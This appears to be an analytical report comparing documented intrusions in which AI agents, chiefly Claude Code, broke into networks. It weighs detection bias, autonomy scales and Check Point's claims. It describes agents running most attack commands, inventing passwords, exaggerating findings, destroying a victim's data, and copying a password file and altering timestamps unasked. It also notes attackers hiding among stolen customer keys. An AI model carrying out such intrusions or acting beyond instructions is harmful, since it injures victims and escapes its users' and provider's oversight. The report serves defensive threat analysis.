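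Other biases affect which customers an AI company catches. An agent attacking dozens of companies sends far more requests than a person who wants one script, so it is probably easier to notice. That would raise the apparent share of AI-run attacks. But a ban can end an attack before the user reaches a victim's network, which makes work inside networks look rarer. Stolen accounts also lower the count. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which hid the activity among the owners' normal requests.

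Incident responders see only victims who noticed an attack and called for help. They probably underestimate how common AI-run intrusions are, because a victim's records seldom show whether a person or a model chose a command. *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where defenders can't see it. Responders also miss attacks on small businesses that can't afford to hire them. If agents can attack a company for about $25, as in the retail campaign, these businesses become more attractive targets, so the number of attacks that responders miss may be growing.

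Finished malware may show no sign of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group was highly confident that a model had helped to create one exploit because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The attacker could easily have deleted both, so counts based on such clues will miss many cases. They can also include false ones, since people sometimes write tidy code with long comments. Counting AI-written malware as an AI-run intrusion would also make the total too high.

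An invented example shows how far apart honest estimates could be. Suppose that agents run 500 of the 10,000 intrusions in a year, or 5%:

- A response firm investigates 1,000 of the intrusions, chosen at random. Agents ran 50 of them, but the evidence reveals this in only one case in ten. The firm reports five AI-run intrusions, or 0.5%.
- An AI company's model plays some part in 2,000 intrusions, and agents ran 300 of these. The company catches half of the agent-run attacks (150) and a tenth of the other 1,700 (170). It reports that AI ran 47% of the attacks it caught.
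- The company then publishes its ten most striking cases. Agents ran eight of them, so the figure rises to 80%.

Each figure is correct for its own sample, and none is close to 5%.

Matching individual attacks across two samples would give a better estimate. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose an AI company lists 40 agent-run intrusions, responders list 20, and four are on both lists. The company has found a fifth of the responders' cases. If it also found a fifth of all cases, there were 200 in total.

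The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other. But AI companies warn victims, who may then call a responder, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss attacks that neither side could recognise as AI-run. Verizon and Anthropic came closest to such a study in 2026, when they compared the types of technique in breach records and attackers' accounts, but they did not match individual attacks.

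## The reports side by side

The tables compare the five cases in Check Point's July report with the extortion that Anthropic reported in August 2025 and the attacks on online retailers that Gambit Security reported in September 2026.

| Case | Attacker | AI tools | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | One criminal | Claude Code | Broke in, sorted stolen data, worked out ransoms, wrote demands | Preferred methods, specific requests |
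| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Claude Code with subagents | Mapped targets, broke in, moved between systems, sorted data | Targets, break-ins, use of passwords, final choice of data |
| Mexican agencies | One criminal or a small group | Claude Code, GPT-4.1 | Claude ran about 75% of remote commands; GPT-4.1 analysed server data | Tax authority as a target, search for identity records, more than 1,000 instructions |
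| FortiGate | Russian-speaking criminal or small group | DeepSeek, Claude | Wrote scripts and attack plans, and may have run tools | Which plans to follow, when to give up |
| Database theft | Unknown | Unknown | Probably chose and ran the final steps | Unknown |
| Bissa Scanner | Probably one criminal | Claude Code, OpenClaw | Helped to maintain the scanner | Which victims to concentrate on |
| Online retailers | Criminal who typed in Chinese | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek | Found its own routes into companies | Which weaknesses to pursue, how to use the access |

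| Case | Targets and successes | Evidence | Who discovered it | Where the AI failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Possibly 17 or more organisations | Provider logs | Anthropic | Nothing reported |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets, up to four break-ins | Provider logs | Anthropic | Invented passwords, exaggerated finds |
| Mexican agencies | Nine organisations, several of which deny a breach | Recovered attacker files | Gambit Security | Could not log in to the water utility's industrial server |
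| FortiGate | More than 600 devices | Recovered attacker files | Amazon; the blog Cyber and Ramen | Plans broke down when conditions changed |
| Database theft | One chain of four systems | Recording of the attacked systems | Sysdig | Nothing visible |
| Bissa Scanner | Millions of websites tested, more than 900 companies breached | Recovered attacker files | The DFIR Report | Nothing reported |
| Online retailers | 105 projects in six days, at least 27 companies compromised | Recovered attacker files | Gambit Security | Destroyed a victim's data while removing traces |

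The AI may still have made mistakes where "Nothing reported" appears. Anthropic had both Claude's report of a password and the failed login, so it could tell that the password did not work. Sysdig had only the commands that reached the attacked machines, and the ones that pointed to an agent spanned 113 seconds. An agent could have made and discarded several bad plans in that time, and Sysdig would not have seen them.

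### How much direction people gave

Check Point's main claim is that AI now runs live intrusions "with minimal human direction". Only three of the seven cases include figures that help test this claim.

| Case | Commands or actions | Time | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | AI took 82–88% of the actions in two examples | People probably spent 3–5% of the time in those examples | 4–6 critical decision points per campaign |
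| Mexican agencies | 5,317 AI commands, 1,088 typed instructions | Not published | Not counted |
| Online retailers | 1,951 typed instructions; number of commands not published | 633 hours for one scanning tool; human hours not published | Not counted |

People took a similar share of the actions in the GTG-1002 and Mexican attacks, but Anthropic and Gambit counted actions differently. The human share was 12 to 18% in Anthropic's two examples, and 17% in Mexico if each instruction and each command counts as one action. Anthropic listed "scans target infrastructure" as a single action, while Gambit counted every command. If each of Claude's 14 actions in the break-in had taken 50 commands, the two human actions would have been 0.3% of the total.

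The Mexican attacker typed about 121 instructions for each agency, 20 to 30 times the number of decision points that Anthropic gave for a GTG-1002 campaign. This comparison is also unfair, because Anthropic counted only "critical" decisions, not every message that GTG-1002's operators typed. For a fairer comparison, Anthropic could release the number of messages, or Gambit could count how many of the attacker's 1,088 instructions approved a target, a break-in or a theft.

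Even a complete count of the attacker's prompts would miss some human direction. Check Point Research reports that Claude copied a password file and altered timestamps on a hacked civil registry server without being asked. Both steps were consistent with standing instructions the attacker had saved earlier, so an investigator could attribute the decisions to either Claude or the attacker.

Published scales of autonomy avoid some of these problems because they are based on the role the person played. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) proposed six levels for security tools, modelled on those used for self-driving cars. At Level 2, an AI suggests a plan and writes code, but a person carries it out. At Level 3, the AI can complete an attack sequence in well-defined situations but needs a person for unusual ones. Level 4 covers a whole security assessment with little human help, and Level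 5 covers every task in all conditions. A system that must wait for a person's approval can be Level 3 at most.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a general scale based on the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent; then a consultant, who gives it advice and direction; then an approver, who only signs off important steps or helps when the agent is stuck; and finally an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

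On this scale, "operator" is therefore the human's role at the lowest level, where AI does least. Check Point uses the word for an AI that does most of the work. Anthropic's usage has also shifted. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that GTG-1002 had used Claude Code as "an autonomous operator".

Both scales date from June 2025, before anyone had published these cases. Their definitions suggest the following ratings:

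| Case | Person's role (Feng and colleagues) | Level (Mayoral-Vilches) |
|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, within a single attack | Close to observer (5) | 3 or 4 |
| GTG-1002 | Approver (4), at times consultant (3) | 3 |
| Extortion | Consultant (3) or collaborator (2) | 3 |
| Mexican agencies | Consultant (3) or collaborator (2) | 3 |
| FortiGate, on Amazon's evidence | Operator (1) | 2 |

Bissa Scanner has no rating because nobody has documented AI taking part in its break-ins, and the database theft has none because nobody knows what the person did.

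Mayoral-Vilches's scale is the less useful of the two for these cases, although it was written for security work. It puts GTG-1002 and the Mexican attacker on the same level, even though GTG-1002 approved a few steps while the Mexican attacker typed instructions throughout. It also counts repairing weaknesses as part of a system's range, but criminals have little reason to repair them. Mayoral-Vilches also helped to develop CAI, the only tool he placed at Level 4.

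The user's role separates the cases better, but Feng and colleagues warned that people who are not paying attention may approve whatever an agent proposes. GTG-1002's operators reviewed hours of work in minutes, so some of their approvals may have been a formality. If so, the operators were closer to observers than the rating suggests.

Feng and colleagues also proposed testing how much help an agent needs by first letting it work alone, then adding human involvement until it succeeds. None of the intrusion reports shows how much help the AI needed. The Mexican attacker may have typed 1,088 instructions because Claude needed them or because the attacker liked to stay in control. A security team could find out by rebuilding one of the hacked networks in a laboratory and giving Claude the same goal with fewer instructions.

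Sophos has a simpler scale, and its ratings broadly agree. Its *A double-edged bleeding edge* calls GTG-1002 the fullest documented example of an AI-orchestrated intrusion, in which a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. It places only "some aspects" of the Mexican breach in that category and puts the attacker's AI-written scripts in a lower one. An attack can also be only partly orchestrated, for example when a person breaks in and then hands over to an agent. The database theft fits that description well, if Sysdig is right about the agent.

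"Minimal human direction" fairly describes GTG-1002's attacks, if Anthropic's examples are typical, and individual attacks on the online retailers. It does not fit the Mexican breach, the case Check Point relied on most. The evidence there supports only the weaker claim that AI ran most of the commands on the victims' machines while a person directed it closely.

### "The same architecture"

In July, Check Point Research wrote that the Mexican attacker "ran the same architecture at scale" as GTG-1002. In its May digest, it had called the two set-ups "similar" in one passage and "the same" in another.

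GTG-1002's framework gave Claude its tasks, combined the results and started each new phase, while people stepped in at a few fixed points.

In the Mexican case, a person moved the work from one step to the next, while software did most of this in GTG-1002's campaign. The attacker typed instructions in session after session, and Dragos described Claude's part as "prompt-and-response interaction". When Claude got stuck, the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through the network, which passwords would open which systems and how likely the victims were to notice, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

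This difference limits how far each method can grow. GTG-1002 could add a target by entering its name and giving a few approvals. At the average rate in the Mexican case, the attacker would have had to type more than a hundred instructions to add another agency. But the Mexican method was much easier to start, because the attacker did not have to build a framework first.

Both attackers used Claude Code to run commands in victims' networks, relied on publicly known techniques, and kept written files that let a new session continue earlier work. But many other attackers share most of these features. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk, and several low-risk attackers used more. GTG-1002 stood out because of the framework that linked its techniques, and no published account of the Mexican breach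 describes one.

Other criminals came closer to GTG-1002's design. The FortiGate attacker wrote a program that collected results from many networks and passed them to two models for planning. The retail attacker used one agent to launch others, which then worked alone for hours. Gambit published the retail case in September, too late for Check Point's July report, but the FortiGate software was already public and appears in the same section of that report.

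The two attackers therefore used the same main tool for the same kind of work, but the evidence does not show that they used the same architecture.

### From states to criminals

Check Point Research wrote in May that AI-orchestrated attacks had moved from experimental use by states to everyday use by criminals. The dates of the known cases do not show this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | A criminal uses Claude Code to extort organisations |
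| July 2025 | Ukraine reports LAMEHUG, malware linked to Russia that asks a model for commands |
| August 2025 | Anthropic publishes the extortion case |
| September 2025 | Anthropic detects GTG-1002; Bissa Scanner is already running |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes the GTG-1002 case; the Mexican attacker begins preparing |
| December 2025 | The FortiGate attacker is using an AI hacking package; the Mexican break-ins begin |

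The extortion case is the clearest problem for Check Point's account. Anthropic identified it about three months before it detected GTG-1002. Claude was breaking into networks and choosing which data to take, not just advising the criminal.

Bissa Scanner was running by September 2025, but that does not show that AI was helping it by then. Check Point Research reported that its OpenClaw assistant used Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Claims Journal, in February 2026 Anthropic was still describing Opus 4.6, another model with the same version number, as one of its latest. That part of the set-up was therefore probably added months after the scanner started.

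The LAMEHUG malware makes the order even less clear. It used a model to produce different commands on different machines in attacks on Ukrainian government targets, and Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian state group APT28, according to Sophos. The model did less for LAMEHUG than Claude Code did for the extortionist, because LAMEHUG was written to request particular kinds of command. But a state was using AI on victims' machines at about the same time as the extortion.

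Check Point may have meant only attacks in which AI coordinates a whole campaign, and GTG-1002 was the first published example of that. By that definition, Check Point's main criminal case, the Mexican breach, is a poor example of the method reaching criminals, because the attacker coordinated most of the campaign by hand. Under a broader definition, a criminal case came before GTG-1002.

"Spread" also suggests that criminals learned the method from states. The Mexican attacker began preparing the month Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 and could have read it, but no published evidence shows that they did. Check Point Research itself wrote in its May digest that the same use of Claude Code had appeared "independently" in criminal and state operations. Anyone could buy the tool, so neither group needed to learn from the other.

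The dates of known cases don't show whether criminals or state groups were first to use AI agents in intrusions. State groups usually take more care to hide, and one may have used agents long before September 2025 without anyone noticing. The evidence supports only the claim that both criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in live intrusions by mid-2025, and that published criminal cases became more common in 2026.

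### How the cases came to light

Check Point wrote that in most of its cases, the attacker's mistakes or monitoring by an AI company revealed the AI's role. This is true of four of the five cases in the July report's section on live attacks. The attackers in the Mexican, FortiGate and Bissa Scanner cases left files where researchers could find them. Cybersecurity News (2026), for example, reported that a misconfigured server exposed the FortiGate attacker's use of DeepSeek and Claude. Anthropic's monitoring revealed GTG-1002. The exception is the database theft, which Sysdig's recording of the attacked systems revealed.

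Sysdig's case also has the least certain evidence of AI, partly because Sysdig saw only the attacked machines. Better monitoring by victims would therefore reveal more suspected cases, but many would remain uncertain.

Victims can also detect an intrusion without detecting the AI behind it. Check Point made this distinction in July but blurred it in *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, which said researchers discovered what had happened in Mexico only after recovering the attacker's files. Mexican officials were already investigating breaches in December. If any of those breaches belonged to this campaign, the victims had noticed the break-ins without knowing that Claude was involved.

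In both Unit 42's first Latin American case and Sophos's discovery of an attacker's device, defenders found the first sign inside a victim's network, and the attacker's own equipment then provided stronger evidence.

Careful attackers may be running many more AI-led intrusions that nobody has noticed, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. Researchers would also find most cases through careless mistakes if only careless criminals used AI agents.

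The number of hidden cases depends on how often attackers expose their files. If one in ten attackers did so and researchers found every exposed server, the three cases found through exposed files would imply about 30 intrusions or campaigns in total. If half of attackers did so, the total would be six. Nobody has measured the real rate, and researchers don't find every exposed server, which would make both totals too low.

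The known cases may also misrepresent how much AI does in the undetected ones. A skilled group that runs its own model and protects its servers might build a better framework and let its agents work unsupervised for longer. Or it might let them do less, because an agent's noisy mistakes could expose the group. GTG-1002 is the closest published example, since it worked to stay hidden and still kept people in charge of the important steps. But Anthropic caught it, so it can't represent the groups that nobody caught.

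Police could provide a better sample, because they sometimes seize criminals' servers after tracing them through payments, informants or other cases, whether or not the owners left anything exposed. Saved conversations with AI agents on those servers would show how often criminals who protected their files used agents, and how many instructions they typed.
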